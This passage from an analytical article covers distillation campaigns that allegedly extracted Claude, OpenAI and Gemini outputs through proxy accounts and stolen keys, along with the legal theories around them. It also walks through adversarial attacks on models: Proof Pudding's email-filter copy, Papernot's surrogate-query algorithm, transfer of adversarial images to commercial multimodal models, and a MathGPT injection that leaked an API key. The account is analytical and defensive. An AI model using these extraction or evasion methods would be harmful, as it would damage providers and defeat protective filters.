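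Traffic per account also varied widely. Alibaba's traffic reportedly peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, no more than an ordinary customer might, so a limit on each account would not have caught this traffic.

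According to Anthropic, the laboratories mostly reached Claude through proxy services, or "transfer stations", which resell access they get by opening accounts with false identities and stolen cards or by using stolen API keys (the credentials that let a program query a model). Some of these services also save and sell their users' conversations, which a laboratory can buy without an Anthropic account. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such conversations from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company.

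All of these figures come from Anthropic, which says it was harmed and also uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that shares Anthropic's concern about Chinese distillation, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the figures are allegations and "not independently verified counts."

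### Customers whose requests went elsewhere

In the September report, Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of their own models. The laboratories could then keep the exchanges as training material. Xiaomi's customers got answers from Xiaomi's model, but the company allegedly saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude.

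The forwarded requests contained whatever the customers had typed. One engineer was building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, and his requests revealed internal code and working credentials. Another user exposed credentials for a Russian government database. A third, who Anthropic believes likely has ties to the Chinese military, submitted camera surveillance data about one person and asked whether they were behaving abnormally. The Xiaomi sessions included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages.

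A doctor who pasted Anna's note into one of these models to save money could have unknowingly sent it to a second company in another country, and perhaps into a training set. That harm would be the same even if distillation were lawful. Anthropic thinks the practices are probably inconsistent with privacy law and with the laboratories' own terms, though it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. Anthropic can describe these sessions only because it examined them, so customers of any hosted model have reason to ask who can read what they send.

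### Accusations from OpenAI, Google and the US government

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee in a letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. The letter described Chinese companies using intermediaries to get round access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained at about the same time of over 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini models. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, and called the practice intellectual property theft.

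OpenAI published a more specific accusation on 30 September, saying that a campaign in July had tried to get its models to reveal reasoning that the service withholds from users, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI did not disclose how many succeeded. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but could not say whether a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

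Outside researchers tested a similar method on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and it worked until the companies changed their systems. The experiment confirmed that the method was real, but it could not show who else had used it.

The US government's fullest statement is a September 2026 joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

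Some of the advisory's details conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). DeepSeek can't have used any of these to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. It released updated versions of both R1 and V3 later that year, and the agencies may have meant those as well. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say the distillation ended.

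Another problem is that the list of models Moonshot allegedly distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets others build on it. Using that model is hardly evidence of taking something restricted. These problems make it unwise to treat the advisory as independent confirmation of each claim about each model. They don't show that the main accusation is false, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

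### The replies

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the company denied that month having used distillation to create it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered a request for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported the February allegations.

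China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a statement translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ministry said that the charges lack evidence and legal backing, that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. It promised to defend China's interests. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports a threat of "countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations to contain Chinese developers.

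A short interval between a competitor's release and a company's own is some evidence against copying, because a company can't easily build a large model from nothing in a few weeks. But distillation often comes late in training, when the student model can already write and needs to get better at particular tasks, and a few weeks could be enough for that. If MiniMax really switched to a new Claude model within a day, copying can also start soon after a release, so a short interval is only weak evidence against it.

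The charge of a double standard is partly right. Asia Times reports that the American company Thinking Machines Lab used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model, and based Inkling's architecture largely on DeepSeek-V3. Anyone who thinks distillation is wrong in itself should object to Inkling too, but someone who objects only to distillation without permission need not, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights for others to build on.

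### How much the copying contributes

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much distillation has improved these models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* also notes that the September disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

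SCSP compared Chinese and American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. It estimated that the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, and about 9 points behind by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, so the gap narrowed mostly before the alleged campaigns and widened during them. The gap might have widened even more without distillation, so these figures don't show that it was useless. SCSP also warns that benchmark results can't be used to separate Chinese engineering from borrowed capability.

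We also can't tell from the quantities whether distillation is the core of development. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions on which a large model trains, so the borrowed answers can't be most of the text, but they could still matter a great deal if they teach skills that the other text doesn't. Anthropic says that distillation brought significant gains in areas such as coding in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. To check this, an outside laboratory would need to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the borrowed answers. When Jagielski and colleagues made a similar comparison with image classifiers, the borrowed answers helped only a little.

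DeepSeek claims to have trained V3 for $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it omits the real cost of data obtained by distillation. If they are right, other companies can't match DeepSeek's result by copying its engineering alone, and part of its apparent efficiency depends on someone else having trained an expensive model first.

### A reported fall in October

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* announced that, according to early evidence, new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that Anthropic's figure refers only to reasoning tokens. Distillers can still train on ordinary answers, which any customer must be able to read, and on conversations they buy from someone else.

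*Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, adds that the figure is based on Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the protections will hold. A provider can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if some attackers have learned to make theirs look like normal traffic, the measured fall will be larger than the real one.

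Honest customers bear some of the cost. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, even when the customer gets no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. It puts the share of false alarms at under 0.1 percent, but 0.1 percent of a billion requests would be a million. Anthropic also says that it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight the campaigns, so many of the alleged thieves were evidently paying, with their own money or someone else's.

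### Is it theft of intellectual property?

Those who call copying a language model theft claim that the developer owns the ability the copier acquires, that the copier takes it by improper means, and that this leaves the developer worse off. The accusers are American, so American law is the natural test of their claims.

Ownership is the weakest part of the claim that copying a language model is theft. Tiwari examines the main legal theories in *Learning or Extraction?* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2026). Copyright is little help, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that it requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. A language model's answers therefore generally have no copyright for the copier to infringe. OpenAI has also given away whatever rights it might have in its models' answers. Its terms make users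 the owners of their outputs, as a court noted in a January 2026 decision described in Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*.

A developer could try trade-secret law instead. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model should qualify easily. But a student model trained on the original's answers contains none of its weights, and the answers are not secret from the customers who receive them. A general ability, such as writing good code, isn't a secret either, and a company can't own it.

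A claim that distillation took a trade secret seems more likely to succeed if it concerns hidden reasoning than if it concerns 151 million ordinary answers. The provider encrypts or summarises the reasoning to keep it from customers, it has obvious value to competitors, and a copier who recovers it has obtained the text that the provider was withholding.

Whether the means are improper depends on how the copier got access. The Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means. It expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is working backward from a known product to learn how it was made. A company that pays for Claude under its own name and studies the answers is doing something close to reverse engineering. A company that lies about its identity and location, or uses a stolen key, would find it much harder to claim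 this exception, because the Act counts misrepresentation as improper.

The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker to scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website and used them to build a competing service. Any visitor could look up a quote, but the appeals court accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret, and that it might be improper to use a bot to collect more quotes than any person could. In 2024 it confirmed that the scraping had been improper. Scale can therefore make a legal difference, although scale alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Tiwari doubts that the ruling covers a paying customer, because an AI provider expressly permits its customers to send queries, whereas the scrapers exceeded the implied permission that a public website gives.

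Contract law fits the ordinary case better. A customer who agrees not to train competing models and then trains one has broken the agreement, and the provider doesn't have to prove that it owns anything. But the agreement binds only the customer who made it. A laboratory that buys saved conversations from a data vendor may not have broken any contract with Anthropic or OpenAI, and a provider would struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign company that signed up under thousands of false names.

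Computer-misuse law has a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access without authorisation, and Tiwari argues that a customer with a valid key and a paid subscription has authorisation, even if the provider would object to the purpose. Her argument doesn't extend to stolen keys or hijacked accounts, which Anthropic says are common in these campaigns. Those look like ordinary computer crime, whether or not anyone trains a model on the results.

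The harm from copying is plausible but hard to measure. The developer still has its model afterward, so what it loses is future sales or a head start, which it can also lose to fair competition. To show a wrongful loss, it would have to separate the customers it lost because the other model was trained on its model's answers from those it lost because the other model was cheaper or open. That requires an estimate of how much distillation contributed to the other model, which nobody has.

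Anthropic also argues that copies lack the original's safeguards and could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If this is true, governments have a serious reason to act. But this harm is to the public, and it would be just as great if the developer had sold the copy willingly.

On this evidence, a company that pays under its own name but breaks the terms of service commits breach of contract, not theft. "Theft" fits the use of stolen API keys and payment cards, and it may fit the copying of hidden reasoning if a court agrees that the reasoning is a trade secret. Most of the alleged campaigns seem to combine these acts, which is partly why the argument about them is so confused.

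Two bills, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the BLADE Act, were still in committee in Congress when Tiwari wrote. They cover only foreign adversaries and foreign entities of concern, so they would not apply to an American company that distilled another's model. Tiwari wants a federal law against large-scale extraction designed to replicate a competitor's model, even through authorised access, with exceptions for research, interoperability testing and benchmarking. The exceptions would be difficult to apply, because a company that benchmarks a model and a company that copies it may send the same million queries and differ only in what they do with the answers.

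### The objection that the laboratories did it first

Critics find the complaints hard to accept from companies that trained on other people's books and web pages without asking. Computer Weekly and The Decoder both make this point.

This objection is a weak defence of distillation, because even if OpenAI wronged a publisher, that doesn't give Moonshot a right to OpenAI's hidden reasoning. But AI companies do have a consistency problem. They have argued that a model learns from a book without taking it, and that authors can't forbid such learning, yet a student model learns from Claude's answers in much the same way. Authors also have a stronger claim to ownership than AI companies do, since authors hold copyright in their books and nobody holds it in most of Claude's answers.

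A developer could reply that the two cases differ in how the copier obtained the material. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on legitimately obtained books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Under a rule based on how the material was obtained, using stolen keys and keeping pirated libraries would both be wrong. There would be less objection to a company that buys a book to train on or one that pays for its queries, apart from any promise the second company made. Anthropic was the defendant in that case, so it can hardly object to the first half of the rule without accepting the second.

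### Stolen weights and disloyal employees

None of these difficulties arises when someone copies the weights themselves. The developer owns the file and keeps it secret, so taking it without permission is theft rather than reverse engineering. The thief gets the exact model, needs no further queries, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

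*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, describes about 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing or threatening staff. It proposes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Almost none of the defences against distillation would help against these attacks; a filter on customers' queries, for example, would not detect an engineer copying a file.

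Employees can also take secrets other than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The prosecutors had records of Ding copying documents that belonged to Google, so they did not need a theory about who owns a model's abilities.

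It is harder to hold a competitor responsible for what its new employees bring with them. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI staff had allegedly taken there. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the case without leave to amend because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A company may therefore have a strong case against an insider it suspects of taking files but no case against the competitor that hired them.

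## How an attack can cascade from one goal or model to another

When a malware author copies a classifier to help a file get past the original, one attack leads to another, and security researchers often say that such threats cascade. Wang and Luan use the word for attacks that pass back and forth between data and models. In general use it covers at least four different things:

- Chained goals: by reaching one goal, the attacker gains something that helps with another, as when a copied classifier helps malware get through.
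- Transfer: an adversarial example made for one model also fools a different model.
- Inherited flaws: several products contain the same component, such as a model that their makers downloaded, and a flaw in the component affects them all.
- Spread between connected systems: one system acts on another's output, so an attack on the first also reaches the second.

In all four, harm spreads through a link, and a defender who breaks the link prevents the later harm. They differ from recurrence, in which the same technique appears independently in several fields. For example, a pirate crops a stolen broadcast to get it past a copyright filter, and a spammer misspells words to get past an email filter. Both evade a classifier, but fixing the copyright filter would not stop the spam.

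Two similar attacks are still a case of recurrence if one attacker borrowed the idea from the other. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, describes how a team at the antivirus company Kaspersky reviewed earlier research before attacking one of the company's own malware detectors. The team found that other researchers had successfully adapted attacks on image classifiers to malware. The idea had spread between fields, but no image classifier's mistake had caused malware to get through. Even a long list of fields in which evasion works is therefore not evidence of a cascade.

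### Proof Pudding

The best-documented chain of goals comes from an attack on Proofpoint's Email Protection, a commercial product that screens incoming mail. Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented it in 2019 at DerbyCon, a security conference. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, describe their code, better known as Proof Pudding, as a tool for stealing scored data and creating "a copy-cat model for abuse." MITRE ATLAS describes what they did.

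1. They discovered that Proofpoint left its model's scores in the headers of emails, the technical information that mail programs normally hide.
2. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores.
3. Each message had several scores, so they looked for the one that best reflected how safe the system considered the message. They chose one that ran from about 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages.
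4. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, ignoring word order.
5. They searched the copy for words with a strong influence. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly.
6. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that got good scores from the real system and went undetected.

In NIST's terms, copying the filter was a privacy compromise and getting the emails through was an integrity violation. The copy linked the two because it had learned to favour the same words as the original, including words like "tyson" that have no obvious connection with safety. It could be useful for this even if it was bad at recognising spam. Pearce and Landers could have looked for such words by trial and error on the real filter, but the copy let them search as long as they liked without sending suspicious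 mail.

Removing the scores from the email headers is the obvious remedy, since recipients have little use for them. ATLAS recommends hiding outputs or making them less precise, and limiting the number of queries. An attacker with a mailbox behind the filter could still see which messages arrived, but would probably need many more messages to copy the filter.

The flaw has an entry in CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* describes the whole chain, from collecting scores to delivering malicious emails. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 3.7, or low, though an older scoring system puts it at 4.3, or medium. A low rating is understandable because a leaked score harms nobody by itself, and the harm depends on what the later emails contain. But a company that ranks its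 repairs by severity could take a long time to fix a flaw that makes later steps of an attack possible.

ATLAS classifies Proof Pudding as an exercise, meaning researchers carried it out to demonstrate a weakness. The exercise shows that the chain works on a commercial product, but not that criminals have used it.

### Longer chains

Some attack chains start with an ordinary break-in. In a 2020 exercise recorded by MITRE ATLAS, Microsoft testers set out to disrupt one of the company's Azure cloud services. They entered the network with a valid account, found the model and its training data, and copied both by conventional means. With white-box access, they could prepare adversarial examples offline, which they then tested on the live service and used to disrupt it. Limits on queries would have done little to stop this, because the testers needed the live service only to check their work.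 Tighter control over who could open the model file would have forced them to find another way.

ATLAS also describes a 2023 exercise against MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn mathematical questions into computer code and then ran the code. A researcher submitted inputs that made the application run code of his choosing. This exposed the application's key for GPT-3, and another input made the application hang. The integrity violation thus led to both the theft of a secret and a loss of availability. An attacker with the key could also have used up the application's query budget. The operators replaced the key and began filtering inputs.

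Wang and Luan go further and argue that a compromise of data or models can "recursively propagate vulnerabilities" through a whole system. But each example in their introduction links only two kinds of attack, such as poisoning that makes membership inference easier. Different researchers demonstrated these links in different experiments, which don't establish that an attacker could combine them all against one target. If each of three steps works half the time, all three work one time in eight, unless the attacker can retry the ones that fail.

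One attack can also interfere with another. Wang and Luan cite a 2025 study in which a backdoor in a model made later extraction less effective. An attacker who wanted both to corrupt a model and to copy it might have to choose between the two.

### Attacking a model through its surrogate

Transfer is often what makes a copy useful for a second attack. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how an attacker can exploit it with nothing but the target's labels. Let O(x) be the label that the target gives to an input x. They define an adversarial example as

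x* = x + δ, where δ is the smallest z such that O(x + z) ≠ O(x)

If x is a photograph of a stop sign, z is a list of changes to its pixels. Many changes would alter the label, and δ is the smallest of them and the one a person is least likely to notice.

No simple formula gives δ for a neural network. Attackers with white-box access approximate it using the gradient, which lists how quickly the model's loss rises as each number in the input increases. An attacker who sees only the target's labels can't calculate its gradient. Papernot and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate on those labels, calculated gradients on the surrogate, and sent the resulting images to the target.

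It is difficult to train a useful surrogate with few queries. An image with M pixels that can each take K values has K^M possible versions, far too many to submit, and surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn. The attack instead used the surrogate to select the queries.

1. Collect a few realistic inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose a type of model that suits the task. The number and size of its layers turned out to matter little.
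3. Ask the target to label all the inputs collected so far.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. From each input x, make a new input x + λ · sgn(J(x)). Here J(x) lists the slopes of the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave x, sgn keeps only their signs, and λ sets the size of the step.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then make adversarial examples for the finished surrogate.

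Step 5 moves each pixel by the same amount, up or down, in the direction that most changes the surrogate's output. The new queries therefore fall where the target's outputs are most useful for training the surrogate. Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The aim is a surrogate whose boundaries between labels lie close to the target's, even if it isn't especially accurate.

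Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models hosted by three commercial services.

| Service | Type of surrogate | Adversarial examples that the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network | 84.24% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 88.94% |

The method also got past some earlier defences, because they made adversarial examples harder to calculate on the target but did not affect the surrogate.

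These tests were fair in that the services trained the models automatically and the researchers didn't know how. But the targets were models the researchers had created in their own accounts, not products that other people relied on. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for customers to train models on their own data, whereas Google had trained Cloud Vision on a large amount of its own data. A surrogate that starts from 100 images of digits can learn to imitate a digit classifier, but it would probably imitate Cloud Vision much less well.

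### Why adversarial examples transfer

Papernot and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradients were correlated with the target's, which may help explain why two models with different weights can make the same mistakes.

Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, developed this into a general account. Suppose the attacker may move an input by a small distance ε. The best direction against the surrogate is along the surrogate's gradient. The same move raises the target's loss by approximately

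ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack transfers well if the gradients point in similar directions (so that cos θ is near 1) and the target is sensitive to small changes (so that ‖g‖ is large).

If an input has two features and the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), a move of length 0.1 along this gradient changes the features by 0.06 and 0.08. If the target's gradient is (4, 3), its loss rises by 0.06 × 4 + 0.08 × 3, or 0.48. An attacker with white-box access could raise it by at most 0.5 with a move of the same length. If the target's gradient is (4, −3), the two effects cancel and the loss doesn't change. If it is (0.4, 0.3), the move is as well aligned with the gradient as in the first case, but the loss rises by only 0.048 because the gradient is a tenth as large.

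Demontis and colleagues found that complicated target models were easier to attack, since they tend to have larger gradients. Increasing the penalty on complexity, λρ(f) in the malware classifier's training formula, can therefore give some protection. The researchers also found that simpler surrogates often produced better attacks, because a complicated surrogate's gradients are erratic and reflect its own peculiarities.

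*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that attacks transfer between models because of faint patterns in the images they learn from. These patterns, called non-robust features, help to predict the label, but people don't notice them and small changes can reverse them. Models trained on similar images learn similar patterns, so a change that plants the "cat" pattern in a photograph of a dog can fool them all.

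Researchers slightly altered photographs of dogs until a classifier identified them as cats, labeled them as cats, and did the same with the other classes. Most of the labels now looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new classifier on these images alone. It did far better than chance on unaltered photographs, so the alterations must have contained something also present in photographs of real cats. Network designs that learned more from such a training set were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from the first classifier.

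The two accounts are partly compatible. If two models rely on the same faint patterns, their gradients will tend to point the same way, so shared features may explain the alignment that Demontis and colleagues measured. Both accounts still seem necessary. Shared features don't explain why a simple surrogate should do better than a complicated one trained on the same data. The gradient formula is only an approximation for small changes, and it doesn't explain why separately trained models should align at all.

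The gradient and features accounts suggest different defences. A developer who accepts the gradient account would try to make the target model less sensitive to small changes. One who accepts the features account would have to stop the model from using patterns that help it on ordinary images, and could expect to lose some accuracy.

### Transfer to current models

Many recent experiments target multimodal models, which take images and text together. The attacker alters a source image so that the model describes it as if it were a different target image. This is harder than Papernot and colleagues' test, in which any wrong label counted as a success, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

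*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports attacks on five commercial models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On 1,000 pairs of images for each model, its new method succeeded 66.7 percent of the time on average, compared with about 45 percent for the better of two earlier methods. Attacks therefore clearly transfer to recent commercial models, but even the best method failed on about a third of the image pairs.

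The method also made a large difference. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 25.0 percent with the stronger earlier method to 55.7 percent with the new one, while on Claude Opus 5 it rose by only 7.3 percentage points. Someone who had tested Luna only with the earlier methods might have concluded that it was fairly safe. A low success rate measures one method against one model, and a better method may appear within months.

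In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers submitted altered images to versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude through the ordinary browser interfaces. All three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The attack on a picture of a bird was less successful. Its target was apparently a pair of scissors, but the descriptions only shifted toward metallic or scissor-like features. Such partial success is of little use to an attacker who needs a filter to classify the image as scissors. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works, but they do show that it can survive whatever processing the companies apply to uploaded images.

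Attacks built on older surrogate models can still work on newer ones. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used ALBEF, a much smaller vision-language model, to alter 5,000 pairs of images and captions, then asked open models whether each pair matched. Its method succeeded 94.1 percent of the time against LLaVA-Mistral-7B and about 70 percent against two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. One earlier method succeeded about 50 percent of the time against the Qwen models. If success means that the model answers "no", random answers would also score 50 percent, so the lower figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models reject unaltered pairs. The paper also found OpenAI's GPT-5 series more robust than GPT-4.1, which suggests that transfer has become harder in at least one family of models.

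### From a face recogniser to a malware detector

All these experiments transfer attacks between models that do similar tasks, so they are not evidence that an adversarial example for a face recogniser will also fool a malware detector.

The attack changes particular inputs, which for a face recogniser are the brightness values of pixels. Darkening the fortieth pixel is a change that cannot be applied to a detector that reads features of a program, such as its length. The angle θ in the formula above exists only if both gradients refer to the same features. Papernot and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows at least what kind of input the target takes and what kind of answer it gives.

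Even if a malware detector displayed each file as a picture, so that the inputs matched in form, the attack would still be very unlikely to work. The face recogniser learned patterns that distinguish one person from another, and there is no reason those patterns should separate harmless programs from malicious ones. Altering the bytes would probably also break the program. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, stresses that the attacker must be able to build a real file with the altered features, whereas almost any small change to an image gives another valid image.

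Demontis and colleagues found the same regularities in handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, but they measured transfer only between models for the same task. The same method of designing attacks carries over from faces to malware, though each new attack still needs its own surrogate and data. A face recogniser and a malware detector could share a weakness for another reason, such as a flaw in software that both use, but that would be an inherited flaw rather than transfer.

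### Do real attackers work this way?

Almost everything described so far was the work of researchers. Critics within the field have long argued that criminals have easier methods.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. They mainly objected to the requirement, built into the formula for x*, that the attacker make only tiny changes. They observed that few attackers face such a restriction. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past software that detects copies, but viewers who want to watch the match will put up with a cropped picture or a large border. Pirates already use such tricks, including filming a television screen.

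Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they may change. The pirate must preserve a particular match, a malware author may write any program that does the intended damage, and other attackers can submit whatever they like. The most restricted attacker must start from a given image and make a change that nobody can detect. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study this case to name at least one realistic example. They explicitly exempt some earlier evasion research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism.

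In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

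In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker whose page will be blocked in a few hours might prefer the faster method, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the time and effort an attack takes.

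Real systems also make surrogates harder to build. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that need many queries. The system's response is delayed and combines several layers, so spammers may not know which layer stopped them or whether a model was involved. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query. It describes the most practical attacks as simple changes made without knowledge of the model.

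One of the real crimes recorded in MITRE ATLAS fits this pattern. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man used stolen identities to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. To pass ID.me's identity checks, he made fake driving licences with photographs of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig in the selfie that the system compared with each licence. He received at least $3.4 million and later went to prison. He did not need a surrogate model, because the system was correctly matching his face to his own photograph on a fake licence.

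Many of the catalogue's other cases are exercises, like Proof Pudding. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from ATLAS, and argues that when academics attack a production system without malice, it is often unclear who would want to do the same with malice.

Defenders of the research have several replies, one of which is that the method matters less than the result. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could run a similar search without computing gradients, by making random changes to a file and keeping whichever works best. This is plausible, although the paper assumes such an attacker and also finds that gradients are good at identifying the changes that matter. Defenders who make this reply largely concede the point about gradients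 but still defend the study of evasion.

Another reply is that a successful attack may leave no trace. The 9,000 phishing pages were found because the detector was uncertain about them. If an attacker had used a surrogate to design a page that the detector confidently accepted, that page would not have been in the sample. Incident databases have a similar weakness, since a victim who finds a malicious email can't usually tell whether its author chose the words by guesswork or with a copied filter. "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge, "but we cannot prove it (yet)!" They call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

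Attacks may also become cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that can produce many varied examples, not the calculation itself. That expense explains why an individual criminal wouldn't bother to build one. But the tool has to be built only once, and its developer could sell it to people who couldn't have built it themselves.

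The objection applies most to work that considers only imperceptible changes to images, and less to chained goals. The attackers in Proof Pudding didn't need their changes to be imperceptible, and the filter gave them the scores they needed. The absence of known crimes is a good reason for a company with a similar product not to spend heavily on a model that resists every small perturbation, but it doesn't justify leaving the scores in the headers, since removing them costs so little.

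## Shared components and connected systems

An attacker who copies a classifier still has to design an attack and carry it out against each target. But when several products share a component, a flaw in that component may already be present in all of them.

Few companies train a large model from scratch. Suppose the hospital downloaded a model and adapted it to write letters, and a bank and a school each built a chatbot on the same model. A flaw in the original weights could affect all three products. Wang and Luan note that this is why foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many applications are built, amplify the consequences of a breach.

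Products can share other parts too. Two competing companies may train separate models on the same collection of web pages, or load their models with the same software library, so that a bug in the library exposes both. They may send their queries to the same provider, so an outage there stops both. A company may not know that it shares a component with a competitor, because one of its suppliers chose the component.

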